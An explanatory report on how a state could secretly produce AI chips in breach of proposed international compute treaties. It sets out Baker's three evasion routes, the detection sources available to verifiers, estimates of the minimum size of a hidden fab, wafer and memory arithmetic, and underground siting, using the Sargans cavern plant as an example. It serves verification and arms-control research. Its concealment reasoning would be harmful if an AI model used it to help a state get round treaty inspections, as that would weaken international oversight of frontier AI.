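# How a state might hide a chip fab: underground sites, cover plants and dispersed production

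## What would a clandestine chip fab be hiding, and from whom?

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. A clandestine fab would be one that a state hides from other states, in breach of an international agreement to report fabs and open them to monitoring. No such agreement is in force, but researchers have drafted several to limit the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Any draft that relies on counting chips has to allow for the possibility that someone is making them in secret.

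One of the fuller drafts is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt work on AI smarter than humans. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training any AI system with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor training above 10²². Outsiders cannot easily tell how much arithmetic a computer has done, but they can count chips, and frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised ones. The draft therefore requires any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to be in a facility that inspectors know about. Sixteen H100s would have to run for roughly two years to reach the banned level.

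Governments are a long way from agreeing to limit chip production. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), American and Chinese officials planned to discuss how to warn each other of safety problems, test advanced systems, and manage misuse around the time of their leaders' November summit in Shenzhen. Limits on chip production are not among the topics it lists.

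### Why the drafts monitor factories as well as chips

According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a coalition needs to hunt for hidden chips only when the agreement begins, provided that monitors follow every new chip from the fab to a controlled building. A secret fab would break that arrangement. It is also worse than a secret stockpile, because it can replace chips that wear out and add more. Scher and colleagues estimate that AI chips last only a few years, and for the same reason they propose stricter rules for chipmaking equipment than for chips. Sales of AI chips between members would normally go through, but a sale of chipmaking equipment would need the consensus of the coalition's governing council.

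Monitoring production looks practical because so few firms can make advanced chips. According to Scher and colleagues, TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, has around 90 percent of the market for the most advanced processor chips. They think only two or three plants run the process used to make most AI chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls this concentration "a governance asset" and advises governments, at a minimum, to let chipmaking equipment spread only to countries likely to comply with later verification. Proposals differ in how much they would require of fabs. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six would track chip production, three include fab inspections, and only two would cap output.

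Making chips would not in itself breach any of these rules. The draft by Scher and colleagues covers plants that make AI chips or could make them, so an advanced line that stands idle or makes phone processors would probably have to be listed too, though the annex that would settle the definitions does not exist yet. The draft also covers fabs that make memory for AI processors, along with testing, packaging and assembly. Where monitors cannot track a plant's output, the plant must stop making AI chips. Research on better ways to fabricate these chips is restricted as well, so the rules reach laboratories as well as factories. A hidden plant that could make no chips more advanced than those for cars and washing machines would probably break no rule, though other states would want to know why it was hidden.

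### Baker's three routes

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, imagined a treaty under which states report the existence, location and serial numbers of their most advanced AI chips and of the machines that make them. He did not recommend this treaty, but used it to show that methods from nuclear inspection could carry over. His system is meant to detect two main breaches: holding many such chips at undeclared sites, and holding many that lack design features the treaty requires, such as a unique identifier. He did not specify how many chips would count as "many". A state could commit the first breach by making chips secretly, and Baker identified three ways to do so.

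A state could report its machines honestly and under-report what they produce. The surplus chips would be made in a declared fab, meaning one that the state has reported and opened to monitoring, so there would be no hidden building. They would leave through the same gates as the legal chips. The operator would have to hide deliveries of more wafers and chemicals than the books justify, as well as the undeclared shipments of chips going out.

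A state could also install undeclared machines inside a declared fab. It would then have something physical to hide, perhaps a room missing from the floor plans or a bay with a false description, and would have to bring the machines in past anyone watching the perimeter. But the site would already have power, water, trained staff and regular deliveries, and its purchases of photoresist would not look unusual.

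The remaining route is a whole undeclared fab, which the state should have reported but did not. Baker writes that chips could "theoretically" come from such a fab, a qualifier he does not apply to the other two routes. The advantage for the state is that no inspector visits routinely. But the state has to hide the construction and explain every purchase, with no legal chip plant on the same site to justify it. Baker would look for signs of building work and for unusual sales by suppliers of machines and materials, then settle suspicions with a challenge inspection, a visit on demand to a suspect site.

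Baker deals separately with chips that go missing from data centres, warehouses or lorries. That is a problem of guarding finished chips, and it would exist even if every fab operator were honest.

### How a chip is made

A specialist supplier grows very pure silicon and slices it into wafers, which are polished discs usually 300 millimetres across. The fab then builds chips on each wafer one layer at a time, either dozens of large processors or many hundreds of small chips.

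Each layer takes a cycle of steps. A deposition tool lays a thin film over the whole wafer, sometimes only a few atoms thick. Another machine spins on a light-sensitive coating called the resist. In the next step, lithography, a scanner projects the pattern for that layer onto the resist from a master plate called the mask. A developing fluid washes away the parts that the light has altered, and an etching tool, usually with a plasma of reactive gas, cuts into the film wherever the resist no longer covers it. At some layers an implanter fires atoms of boron, phosphorus or arsenic into the silicon to change how it conducts, and a burst of heat repairs the damage. Wet baths and sprays repeatedly clean off residue. A polishing machine grinds the surface flat so that the next image will focus, and the cycle repeats.

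The early cycles form the transistors, a stage engineers call the front end of line. The later cycles, called the back end of line, add the metal wiring, which takes a dozen or more layers on an advanced chip. When the wafer is complete, fine probes test every chip, a saw cuts the wafer apart, and a packaging plant mounts the working chips on a base that connects them to other electronics. For an AI processor, the packaging plant also places stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor chip. HBM is made in different fabs with a different process, and Koopmanschap and Barten count three firms that make it: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A hidden processor fab would therefore be only part of what a state needs to produce AI processors in secret.

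Manufacturers rank their processes by "node", a figure in nanometres that once measured a feature on the chip and is now more of a label. Cars, appliances and power controls mostly use chips made at mature nodes, 28 nanometres and coarser. AI chips need an advanced node, of the 7-nanometre class or finer, which is harder to manufacture largely because of the lithography.

How fine a line a scanner can print depends on the wavelength of its light and on how wide a cone of light its optics can take in, a number called the numerical aperture. For a dense pattern of parallel lines, half the distance from one line to the next cannot go below this limit:

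smallest half-pitch = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Most scanners use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best of them work at a wavelength of 193 nanometres with an aperture of 1.35, which puts the limit at about 36 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use light of 13.5 nanometres, and the standard models have an aperture of 0.33, for a limit of about 10 nanometres. The tightest wiring on a 7-nanometre-class chip repeats roughly every 40 nanometres, a half-pitch of 20, which EUV can print in one pass but DUV cannot.

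DUV can produce features this fine through multiple patterning. In one version, the fab prints every other line, etches it, then coats the wafer again and prints the missing lines in the gaps. In another, it deposits a thin film on both sides of each printed line and removes the line itself, leaving two walls in its place. These methods work well enough that TSMC's first 7-nanometre process used no EUV. But they require several rounds of deposition, etching, cleaning and measurement instead of one, and where the fab prints more than one pattern, it has to align each with the last to within a few nanometres.

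Extra steps also lower yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. In a hypothetical process of 1,000 steps, a realistic order of magnitude for an advanced chip, 37 percent of the chips work at the end if each step spares 99.9 percent of them, and 90 percent do if each step spares 99.99 percent. A fab that already has very low error rates can therefore tolerate a few hundred more steps, but one with higher error rates would lose a much larger share of its working chips.

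Only ASML of the Netherlands makes EUV scanners, so a state that wants to buy one secretly must deceive the company or find someone who already has one. Doing without EUV makes a fab harder to hide in another way, because it needs more of every other kind of machine and more floor space for them.

### What a fab consists of

The machines stand in the cleanroom, where fans push filtered air down from the ceiling and out through a perforated floor, because a speck of dust too small to see can cover hundreds of circuit lines. Temperature, humidity and vibration also have to stay within narrow limits. The subfab, below or around the cleanroom, holds vacuum pumps, chillers, gas and chemical supply lines and waste treatment equipment. Utility buildings beyond it purify water, supply nitrogen and other gases in bulk, provide cooling, step down the electricity and clean up what leaves the site.

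Much of the work of hiding a fab would go into hiding its utilities, because satellite images can show cooling towers, gas tanks, a substation and exhaust stacks, but not the inside of a cleanroom.

The trade magazine Semiconductor Digest gives figures for a large modern fab from Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, an engineering firm that has worked on close to 300 fabs. The cleanroom can cover about 40,000 square metres, the area of five or six football pitches, and hold 2,000 process tools. Each tool has on average 50 connections to pipes, ducts and cables, which implies 100,000 connections, though the magazine gives the total only as "over 50,000". The whole project costs more than $20 billion. Most of that goes on things inside the building, and the facility itself takes $4–6 billion.

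Building Exyte's example fab takes 30 to 40 million work-hours, 83,000 tons of reinforcing steel, about 600,000 cubic metres of concrete and about 9,000 kilometres of cable. Blaschitz mentioned one very large fab in Taiwan that was built in about 20 months, compared with a typical 38 months in the United States from permits and design to the first wafers. At 2,000 hours per worker per year, 30 to 40 million hours would require 9,000 to 12,000 full-time workers over 20 months, or around 5,000 to 6,000 over 38 months. All of them would know they had worked on something large. Exyte's example is a commercial plant built to compete on price, and a secret one could be far smaller, but the example shows how far a clandestine builder would have to depart from usual practice.

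### Who would be looking

Other states can look for a secret fab without the host's permission. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list five sources that a state can use from outside: satellite and aerial sensing, insiders who talk, data on energy use, customs records and financial intelligence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and co-authors, 2025) suggests that news reports and social media posts could also reveal secret construction. That suggestion concerns data centres, but workers with phones could expose a fab's building site in the same way. Wasil and colleagues name local chip manufacture as one way to get round customs records, so a secret fab is itself a means of evasion, at least once its machines are in place.

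International inspectors would have better access than intelligence agencies but a narrower view. The nuclear record suggests that they would often rely on those agencies for leads. Baker looked at the four states where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) investigated what proved to be undeclared nuclear facilities. Tips from national intelligence agencies mainly or entirely led it to the facilities in Syria, North Korea and Iran. In Iraq, it had exceptional powers from the UN Security Council after the Gulf War. Its ordinary procedures did not make the discovery in any of the four. Nearly all of this happened in states without the stronger inspection rules that the agency introduced later, so the record may understate what a modern inspectorate could find. Even so, a state with a hidden fab would have more to fear from foreign intelligence services and its own employees than from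 a scheduled visit.

Nuclear inspectors' instruments can detect, at some distance, the distinctive uranium particles that enrichment plants release. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI, though his remark fits data centres better than fabs, which take in and give off unusual chemicals.

### Going underground, using a cover, spreading out

A state has three broad strategies against these observers. Putting the fab underground is meant to defeat overhead sensing, because there is no large new building to photograph and rock or soil masks part of the heat. A cover facility, which is a plant or institute with some other real or pretended purpose, stays in plain view but gives analysts an innocent explanation for the building, the electricity bill, the chemical deliveries and the people in cleanroom suits. Dispersal splits the work among several sites so that each one is too small, or draws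 too little power, to attract attention.

Wasil and colleagues describe versions of all three strategies for data centres: burying them and pumping the heat into a large body of water, disguising them as power plants, and distributing the computing across smaller sites. Fabs are harder to hide because they need wafers, gases and acids for as long as they run, whereas a data centre that already has its chips needs little more than electricity, cooling and a network connection. If a fab's steps are split between sites, half-finished wafers also have to travel between them without picking up dust. Whichever strategy the state uses, it has to get the machines from somewhere. This is one reason why Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), could judge that a covert chip supply chain would be "very difficult" to build without considering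 where the state would put it.

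## How small could a secret fab be and still matter?

A fab that makes a few hundred wafers a month should be easier to bury, disguise or split up than one that makes tens of thousands. But a fab cannot shrink in proportion to its output, because a working production line has a minimum size.

### How many chips would matter

Baker left open how many secret chips would count as "many", but pointed out that inspectors need a lower threshold for each way of cheating than for the total, because the amounts they might miss add up. If a treaty could survive 100,000 hidden chips in total, inspectors would still need to catch a fab that made 100,000, since other chips might have gone missing from data centres.

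The number of chips that matters depends heavily on how much AI training a treaty allows. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets the limit at 10²⁴ operations. Koopmanschap and Barten list higher limits from other proposals: 10²⁵ in one by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 10²⁷ in both *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The table shows how long a hidden stock of H100s would take to reach each limit. It uses Scher and colleagues' assumption that the chips do 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed.

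| Hidden H100s | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 20 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |

A thousand chips are plenty if the limit is 10²⁴ operations, but if it is 10²⁷, even 10,000 chips would take about three years, and some would wear out before the run finished.

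Another benchmark is the number of chips a state could already be hiding when the treaty begins. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. They conclude that nobody can rule out an actively concealed data centre equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. A secret fab that made 5,000 chips a year would add little to that uncertainty at first. One that made 100,000 a year would match the top of the range within a year, and could sustain a stock of 400,000 if each chip lasted four years.

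A reasonable baseline is therefore 100,000 H100-class chips made in one year, though far fewer would be a concern under a strict treaty. The state would also have to hide the chips while they ran. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s need about 10 megawatts, so all 100,000 would draw about 100 megawatts, whether at one site or several.

### From chips to wafers

A chip that is still part of a wafer is called a die. Dies are rectangular and wafers are round, so some of the wafer's area goes to waste at the edge. Engineers estimate the number of whole dies with this formula:

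dies per wafer = π(d/2)² ÷ A − πd ÷ √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the area of a die, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the rim. According to Nvidia, the H100's processor die measures 814 square millimetres, which is close to the largest that a standard scanner can print in one exposure. For a 300-millimetre wafer, the formula gives 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 dies.

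Some of those will not work. If chip-killing defects land at random, with an average of D per square centimetre (the defect density), then the share of dies that escape them all is:

yield = e^(−A × D)

A defect density of 0.1 per square centimetre is good for an advanced process. At that density, an H100 die, which covers 8.14 square centimetres, would have 0.814 defects on average. The Poisson yield model predicts that 44 percent of dies would have none, leaving 28 good dies per wafer. Actual yields on large dies are usually somewhat better than the model predicts, because real defects tend to cluster on the same dies. However, a hidden fab would probably have more defects.

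At 28 good dies per wafer, 100,000 chips take about 3,600 wafers, or 300 a month for a year, which is tiny by commercial standards. *Methodology*, in which the research organisation Epoch AI explains how it estimates the supply of AI chip components, puts TSMC's output of 5-nanometre-class wafers at 576,000 in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, TSMC makes 3,600 in about 14 hours. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, conservatively estimated that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and finer by the end of 2025. The baseline of 300 a month is 0.7 percent of that.

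A strict treaty would be even harder to police by counting wafers, because a single wafer holds enough working dies to exceed the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would allow outside declared sites.

The figure of 300 wafers a month could be too high, because a die can have defects and still be useful. The full H100 design has 144 processing blocks, but Nvidia's main version uses only 132 of them, and a lower-power version uses 114. A defect in a spare block need not ruin the chip. If half of the die's area could tolerate defects, 67 percent of dies would be usable instead of 44 percent, and the state would need only 200 wafers a month. Smaller dies would also help, because a defect that would spoil one full-size die spoils only one of two half-size dies. By the same formulas, a state that joined half-size dies in pairs, with no spare blocks, would need about 180 wafers a month, though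 the connection would reduce performance somewhat.

A fab using an older process would need to make more wafers. TSMC makes the H100 on a 5-nanometre-class process. The H100's predecessor, the A100, is a 7-nanometre chip with a die of nearly the same size. Nvidia gives the A100's peak speed as 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, against roughly 1,000 trillion for the H100, so matching 100,000 H100s would take about 320,000 A100s, or 950 wafers a month at the same yield. The older process may account for only part of this difference, since Nvidia attributes a factor of two to a redesign of the units that multiply matrices. A state that achieved the same gain at 7 nanometres would need about 480 wafers a month, but the redesigned units use more transistors, and fewer transistors fit on a 7-nanometre die.

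### Why the line would not shrink to match

Exyte's example of a large commercial fab, described earlier, has 2,000 tools in 40,000 square metres of cleanroom. If it makes 50,000 wafers a month, which is typical for a plant of that size, a proportionally smaller fab making 300 wafers a month would have 12 tools in 240 square metres. That is too few tools to make an advanced chip, because the process requires far more than 12 kinds of machine.

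A small fab would leave much of its lithography capacity unused. Suppose each wafer needs 80 exposures and a scanner can expose 200 wafers an hour. One scanner would then handle a month's production of 300 wafers in 120 hours, or five days, and stand idle for the rest of the month. The state would still have to buy a whole scanner, along with whole implanters, furnaces, polishers and the many deposition and etching tools, each set up for particular materials. Even two machines of the same type may not be interchangeable. Copper ruins transistors, for example, so a tool that has handled copper wiring cannot go back to working on wafers at the transistor stage.

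imec, a large chip research centre in Belgium, needed every front-end tool for its first 300-millimetre wafer line, even though it wanted to make only a few wafers. *IMEC concludes FEOL installation and enters into alliances for copper/low-k interconnect technology* (2005) reports that imec installed the full set and showed that the tools worked with its first test wafers. It planned to bring in more of the equipment for copper wiring in the second half of that year.

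One of each tool would not be enough, because tools break down. If each were out of service 10 percent of the time and repairs took 12 hours on average, a wafer going through 1,000 steps would reach a broken tool about 100 times and spend about 50 days waiting. Some of those waits would ruin the wafer, because its exposed surface degrades within hours after certain steps. Engineers call the longest safe wait the queue time. When a tool is down, a commercial fab sends the wafer to an identical one. A hidden fab would need duplicates at least for the steps with short queue times, and a good stock of spare parts for the other tools.

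The line also needs metrology machines, which measure line widths, film thickness and the alignment between layers, and detect defects. They let engineers catch errors while there is still time to correct them. A fab that makes few wafers can manage with fewer machines of each type, but it still needs nearly every type.

Output also limits how fast engineers can learn. Suppose they change one step and want to know whether yield has risen from 44 to 45 percent. By ordinary statistical standards, they would have to compare about 39,000 dies made the old way with as many made the new way. That would take about 600 wafers of each, which is four months of the hidden line's entire output. SMIC could process that many in a day. Engineers have quicker methods, such as inspecting wafers between steps or running "short loops", in which a wafer goes through only the part of the process under study.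 Even so, a line that starts 300 wafers a month would improve slowly and use up many wafers before it made its first saleable chip.

Staff numbers would not fall in proportion to output either. Even a small fab needs people who understand each type of machine and people to run it on every shift, so cutting output from 100,000 chips a year to 10,000 would do little to reduce the number of potential whistleblowers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that international rules combined with whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect a covert chip supply chain.

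### The smallest lines that exist

Research centres run advanced tools at low volume, so they are the best available guide to how small a line can be. The closest match to the baseline is in Albany, New York. NY CREATES's *Infrastructure and Capabilities* describes a pilot line there with 100,000 square feet (about 9,300 square metres) of cleanroom and a full set of tools for developing 7- to 5-nanometre processes, including EUV. The line runs around the clock and can start more than 10,000 wafers a year through the full process, or more than 40,000 in short loops. The full-process figure is over 830 wafers a month, nearly three times the baseline.

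Albany's capacity does not prove that a line of its size could mass-produce AI chips. NY CREATES lists 7- to 5-nanometre work as development, and the established process it offers for customers' own designs is 65-nanometre. A fab that has the machines for a process may still be far from getting 44 percent of very large dies to work.

imec's line in Leuven is slightly smaller. imec's *Infrastructure* gives it 8,000 square metres of cleanroom for 300-millimetre wafers, and a brochure from imec offers customers prototypes and low volumes, below 1,000 wafers a year. That figure describes a service, and the machines could presumably process more. The line is also still growing. According to *imec opens NanoIC pilot line to drive innovation in sub-2 nm SoC*, imec and its partners will add more than a hundred tools over five years, and imec will build another 4,000 square metres of cleanroom, to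 develop processes beyond 2 nanometres.

Fraunhofer IPMS's *300 mm CMOS Cleanroom* describes a smaller site in Dresden, with 2,700 square metres and more than 80 tools for processing and analysis. The centre specialises in developing particular steps, such as thin-film deposition, polishing and cleaning, and in testing new equipment for chipmakers and their suppliers. A so-equipped site can therefore do useful research on parts of a process, but it probably has too few tools to make a complete advanced processor.

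The Albany and Leuven centres do not give tool counts, so the table roughly estimates them from floor area. Exyte's example fab has 20 square metres of cleanroom per tool and the Dresden centre has up to 34. The estimates assume that Albany and Leuven fall in between.

| Line | Cleanroom, m² | Tools | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exyte's example of a large commercial fab | 40,000 | 2,000 | not given |
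| SMIC, all lines at 7 nm and finer, end of 2025 | not given | not given | 45,000 (estimate) |
| Albany pilot line | 9,300 | 270–460 (estimate) | over 830 |
| Leuven 300 mm line | 8,000 | 240–400 (estimate) | under 83 offered to customers |
| Dresden research line | 2,700 | over 80 | not given |

A hidden line making one product could leave out some of what research centres need, such as rival machines kept for comparison, but it would need more duplicates of the machines that fail most often. A plausible minimum is 150 to 300 tools in 3,000 to 9,000 square metres of cleanroom, about the floor area of a large supermarket, plus space for the subfab and utilities. This range is inferred from lines built for other purposes, and the true minimum could lie outside it. It is fairly clear, though, that floor area shrinks much less than output, since the hidden line would need around 8 to 23 percent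 of the floor area of Exyte's example for less than 1 percent of its likely output.

Such a line could probably make more than 300 wafers a month. At Albany's 830 wafers a month and 28 good dies per wafer, it would produce about 280,000 dies a year, so inspectors who found a fab the size of a supermarket should not assume that its output was negligible. A state would also save little by aiming lower, since a fab for 10,000 chips a year would need nearly all the same machines.

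This complicates a prediction by Koopmanschap and Barten. They think covert fabs cannot produce frontier AI chips today because the plants would be too large and complex, but will become feasible as a violation requires less computing. Needing fewer chips would not make a fab much smaller if it was already near its minimum size. Needing less advanced chips might make it smaller, because older processes have fewer steps and use less demanding machines. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect a secret fab to remain larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplies, which fits the estimates here.

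### Memory and packaging

Processor dies would be of limited use without high-bandwidth memory. Each Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of it in five stacks, so 100,000 H100s need 500,000 stacks. A 16-gigabyte stack typically consists of eight memory dies on top of a base die. That makes 4 million memory dies and 500,000 base dies.

If each die measures 110 square millimetres, roughly the footprint of a stack, the same formulas give 579 dies per wafer, of which about 519 are good. The memory would then take about 8,700 wafers, or 720 a month, even if no stacks were lost in assembly. That is more than twice as many wafers as the processors need, so a state that hid only its processor line would be hiding less than a third of the wafers in its AI chips.

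A state might avoid making memory by buying it before the treaty took effect. Finished stacks keep well, and half a million of them, without trays or wrapping, would fill about 40 litres, the volume of a cabin suitcase. Chip companies already buy memory ahead of time. Epoch AI assumes that HBM made up most of the data-centre share of the $3.8 billion in raw materials that Nvidia held in January 2026. But buying this much quietly would be hard while supplies are short. IFP, an American think tank, notes that TSMC and the main memory makers report far more demand than they can meet in 2026, with some customers offering double the usual price. A stockpile would also run out, and a fab meant to replace worn-out chips for many years would need a continuing supply.

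The state could instead use ordinary memory and accept slower chips. Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent by arithmetic speed alone, so a processor without HBM would still count in full towards their limit, even though it would spend much of its time waiting for data.

Packaging would also take wafers. In TSMC's CoWoS method, a thin sheet of silicon called the interposer carries the wiring between the processor and its memory stacks. The H100 design has room for six stacks, so the interposer must cover at least about 1,500 square millimetres, and about 29 of that size fit on a wafer. For 100,000 packages, the state would need about 3,500 interposer wafers, or 290 a month. TSMC could process 65,000 to 75,000 a month at the end of 2025, according to the industry reports that Epoch AI uses. An interposer is easier to make than a processor because its wiring is much coarser, but a failed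 package can destroy a good processor and five good memory stacks.

Memory and packaging may also give a verifier clearer evidence of AI chip production than processor wafers do. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12 percent of the world's advanced logic wafers in 2025, but more than 90 percent of CoWoS packaging capacity and of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value. An unexplained order for half a million HBM stacks would therefore almost certainly be for AI, whereas a batch of advanced wafers could be meant for phones or laptops.

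## Can an advanced fab be made to work underground?

Hydroelectric companies, armies and physicists have been digging caverns for decades, and some are large enough for a small advanced line. It would be harder to run several hundred delicate machines inside one, supply them with air, power and water, and remove their heat and waste. The closest precedent is a chip plant that a Swiss company openly built in a mountain to save money.

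### The plant at Sargans

ESPROS Photonics makes light sensors, including chips that measure distance by timing reflected light. The company announced a plant costing 120 million Swiss francs at the Gonzen, a mountain in eastern Switzerland, in *Sargans gets new microchip plant* (2007). The main cavern is 18 metres high, 18 metres wide and 100 metres long, with a smaller one beside it, according to *Underground Chip Factory*, a page from Amberg Engineering, which designed the caverns. The project began in 2007 and the site opened in 2009.

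*Made in Switzerland...inside a mountain* (Hewett, 2011) reports 2,700 square metres of class 1 cleanroom there, plus 500 square metres of a lower grade. Class 1 allows at most one particle of half a micrometre or larger in each cubic foot of air. The floor of the main cavern covers only 1,800 square metres, so the cleanroom must occupy more than one level or extend into the smaller cavern.

Enrico Marchesi, the company's head of marketing, told Hewett that the main reasons for the site were financial. Solid rock made expensive vibration isolation unnecessary. The air in the mountain stayed at 14°C all year, which made climate control cheaper. The company bought no land and paid only small royalties, as a mine would. It also sold the excavated rock for a seven-digit sum. Beat De Coi, the chief executive, later claimed in AutoSens' *Next generation pulse time-of-flight sensors for autonomous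 driving with ESPROS* that the hole had a "negative cost" because of these sales. That seems unlikely, because Amberg Engineering puts the overall cost of its project at 13 million francs, and a seven-digit sum is below 10 million.

Sargans has two serious limits as a precedent for an AI chip fab. ESPROS's process starts from a 150-nanometre baseline, which the industry introduced around 2000 and which is coarse even for a mature node. And in 2011 an outside foundry still processed the wafers, while ESPROS itself handled testing, packaging and work on the back of the wafer. Marchesi hoped to have the fab fully operational within two years.

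No public account shows that this happened. In August 2012, ESPROS told readers of Image Sensors World that its goal was a complete Swiss manufacturing chain, and confirmed that outside partners still did parts of the work (*ESPROS Offers Open Interview*, 2012). *Espros, Taiwan Semiconductor Finalize Mass Production Contract* (2017) reported that the company had handed mass production of its new generation of sensors to TSMC after an 18-month project to adapt the process. The duties in a June 2025 ESPROS job advertisement, *Senior semiconductor technology expert*, include coordinating with external foundries and improving the company's own "backside and coating processing".

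The company still produces something in Sargans. ostjob.ch's *ESPROS Photonics AG Jobs* lists an opening from September 2026 for a head of processes and technology, whose duties include planning and buying production equipment. A company video in Silicon Semiconductor's *High performance TOF chips* (2026) presents the chips as designed and produced in the Swiss Alps. The most likely explanation is that ESPROS uses the caverns to thin, coat, test and package wafers that other firms have processed. This work needs clean air and steady floors, but it avoids most of the lithography, etching and deposition that would make an advanced fab difficult to run underground. Sargans therefore shows that a company can build a very good cleanroom in a mountain at a reasonable price, but not that anyone has made a chip there from a bare wafer.

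### Vibration

Floor vibration can ruin a layer by upsetting the scanner's alignment. Engineers rate floors with the vibration criteria (VC) curves, which grew out of work by Colin Gordon and Eric Ungar in the early 1980s. Engineers measure the floor's root-mean-square velocity in a series of narrow frequency bands, and the floor meets a criterion only if the velocity in every band is below the limit.

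| Criterion | Limit, micrometres per second | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| VC-A | 50 | Ordinary optical microscopes |
| VC-B | 25 | Lithography of lines down to about 3 micrometres |
| VC-C | 12.5 | Lithography of lines down to about 1 micrometre |
| VC-D | 6.25 | Electron microscopes and demanding lithography |
| VC-E | 3.1 | The most sensitive lithography and measurement tools |
| VC-F | 1.6 | Exceptionally quiet research rooms |
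| VC-G | 0.8 | Exceptionally quiet research rooms |

*Vibration as a Parameter in the Design of Microelectronic Facilities* (Gordon and Ungar, 1983) recommended a limit of 1,000 microinches per second or lower for the fabs of its day. This limit equals the VC-B vibration criterion and is a fifth of the slightest vibration people can feel. Designers of advanced fabs now usually aim for VC-D or VC-E where the scanners stand, although the scanner manufacturer's own specification takes precedence. Even a floor that just meets VC-E moves by about 50 nanometres if it vibrates ten times a second. Scanners therefore have their own isolation systems, and the floor only has to keep its motion within the range those systems can correct.

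Building inside a mountain reduces vibration from outside, because roads, railways and wind shake stiff rock much less than soft ground. This matters because protecting a building on a noisy site can be quite expensive, as Gordon and Ungar warn. But Amberg Engineering's promise of "no vibrations" is overstated. Depth alone gives limited protection, because the surface waves from traffic fade over a depth comparable to their wavelength. In hard rock, a wave that vibrates ten times a second can be about 300 metres long, and Amberg Engineering notes that the rock above the Sargans caverns is thin in places. Much of the benefit comes from the stiffness of the rock and the distance from traffic, which a surface site on bedrock in a quiet valley could also offer.

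The larger problem is vibration from the fab itself. Gordon and Ungar identify the machinery that serves the cleanroom, such as air handlers, chillers and large pumps, as the main source of vibration in a working fab. Building underground doesn't remove this source, because the machinery and the scanners are both inside the rock. Hard rock could even make the problem worse, since it absorbs less vibration than soil does and would carry a chiller's vibration from one cavern to the next. Scanners also shake the floor, because they move the stages that hold the wafer and the mask back and forth at several times the acceleration of gravity, and counterweights cancel most but not all of the force.

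People add to this by walking about. Gordon and Ungar give a formula for the peak floor velocity that footsteps cause:

peak velocity = C ÷ (k × f₀)

Here k is the stiffness of the floor, f₀ is its natural frequency, and C depends on the walker's weight and pace. Doubling both the stiffness and the natural frequency cuts the vibration to a quarter. By this formula, a slab lying directly on rock would vibrate very little, but most fab operators want a basement under the cleanroom for pumps and pipes, so the cleanroom floor is a suspended deck. Gordon and Ungar analysed measurements from 13 operating fabs, all with good vibration isolation, and found that the vibration always peaked around the floor's natural frequency. Its strength depended closely on how stiff the floor was in the middle of a span. An underground fab with a basement would have the same weakness, even if its columns stood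 on rock.

Builders can deal with this by standing the scanners on thick piers that rise from the rock and do not touch the surrounding floor. They can also move the supporting equipment to the side or overhead, as Ilya Zabelinsky, who founded a research group on this equipment, mentions to Padmanabhan in *Subfab*. *Structural Engineering's Importance in Semiconductor Fab Design* (Cheshire and Brown, 2024) recommends separating the central utility plant from the cleanroom and hanging its pipes on springs. For an underground fab, that means digging a second cavern at some distance from the first, rather than putting up a second building. These are ordinary measures, but they cancel part of the saving that attracted ESPROS to the mountain.

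### Fitting the line into the rock

The rest of this section uses the example of a hidden line that starts 3,000 wafers a month and has 8,000 square metres of cleanroom. That area is towards the upper end of the range estimated earlier for a minimum line, and allows far more space per wafer than a commercial fab does. With 28 good dies per wafer, the line could make about a million H100-class processors a year, ten times the baseline.

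The example line would fill five caverns the size of the main one at Sargans, with one level of cleanroom in each. The 18-metre height would be just enough. A subfab might take 5 metres, the cleanroom floor and the grating above it 1.5, the cleanroom itself 5, and the filters, fans and ducts over the ceiling 4, leaving 2.5 for the curve of the roof. Large commercial fabs often have a second level of supporting equipment underneath, which would have to go elsewhere. The line would also need at least one or two more caverns for chillers, water treatment, transformers and gas supply.

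Engineers can dig much wider halls where the rock is strong. The ice hockey arena built inside a mountain in Gjøvik, Norway, for the 1994 Winter Olympics has a span of 61 metres. A hall that wide could hold the whole cleanroom if it were about 130 metres long. Several narrower caverns would be safer to dig in ordinary rock, but wafers would have to travel further between machines. The connecting tunnels would also have to be clean, or at least have a reliable way of moving wafers in sealed pods.

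The machines are easier to move underground than their size suggests. An assembled EUV scanner weighs around 180 tonnes, but it travels in about 40 freight containers and installers assemble it on site, so a tunnel big enough for a lorry would do. The crates would need protection from hard knocks and have to stay within their temperature limits. The cavern would need cranes, strong floors and a clean area for unpacking. The scanner also needs room nearby for a powerful laser, power supplies and vacuum pumps, so the cavern's designer must know early which model it will house.

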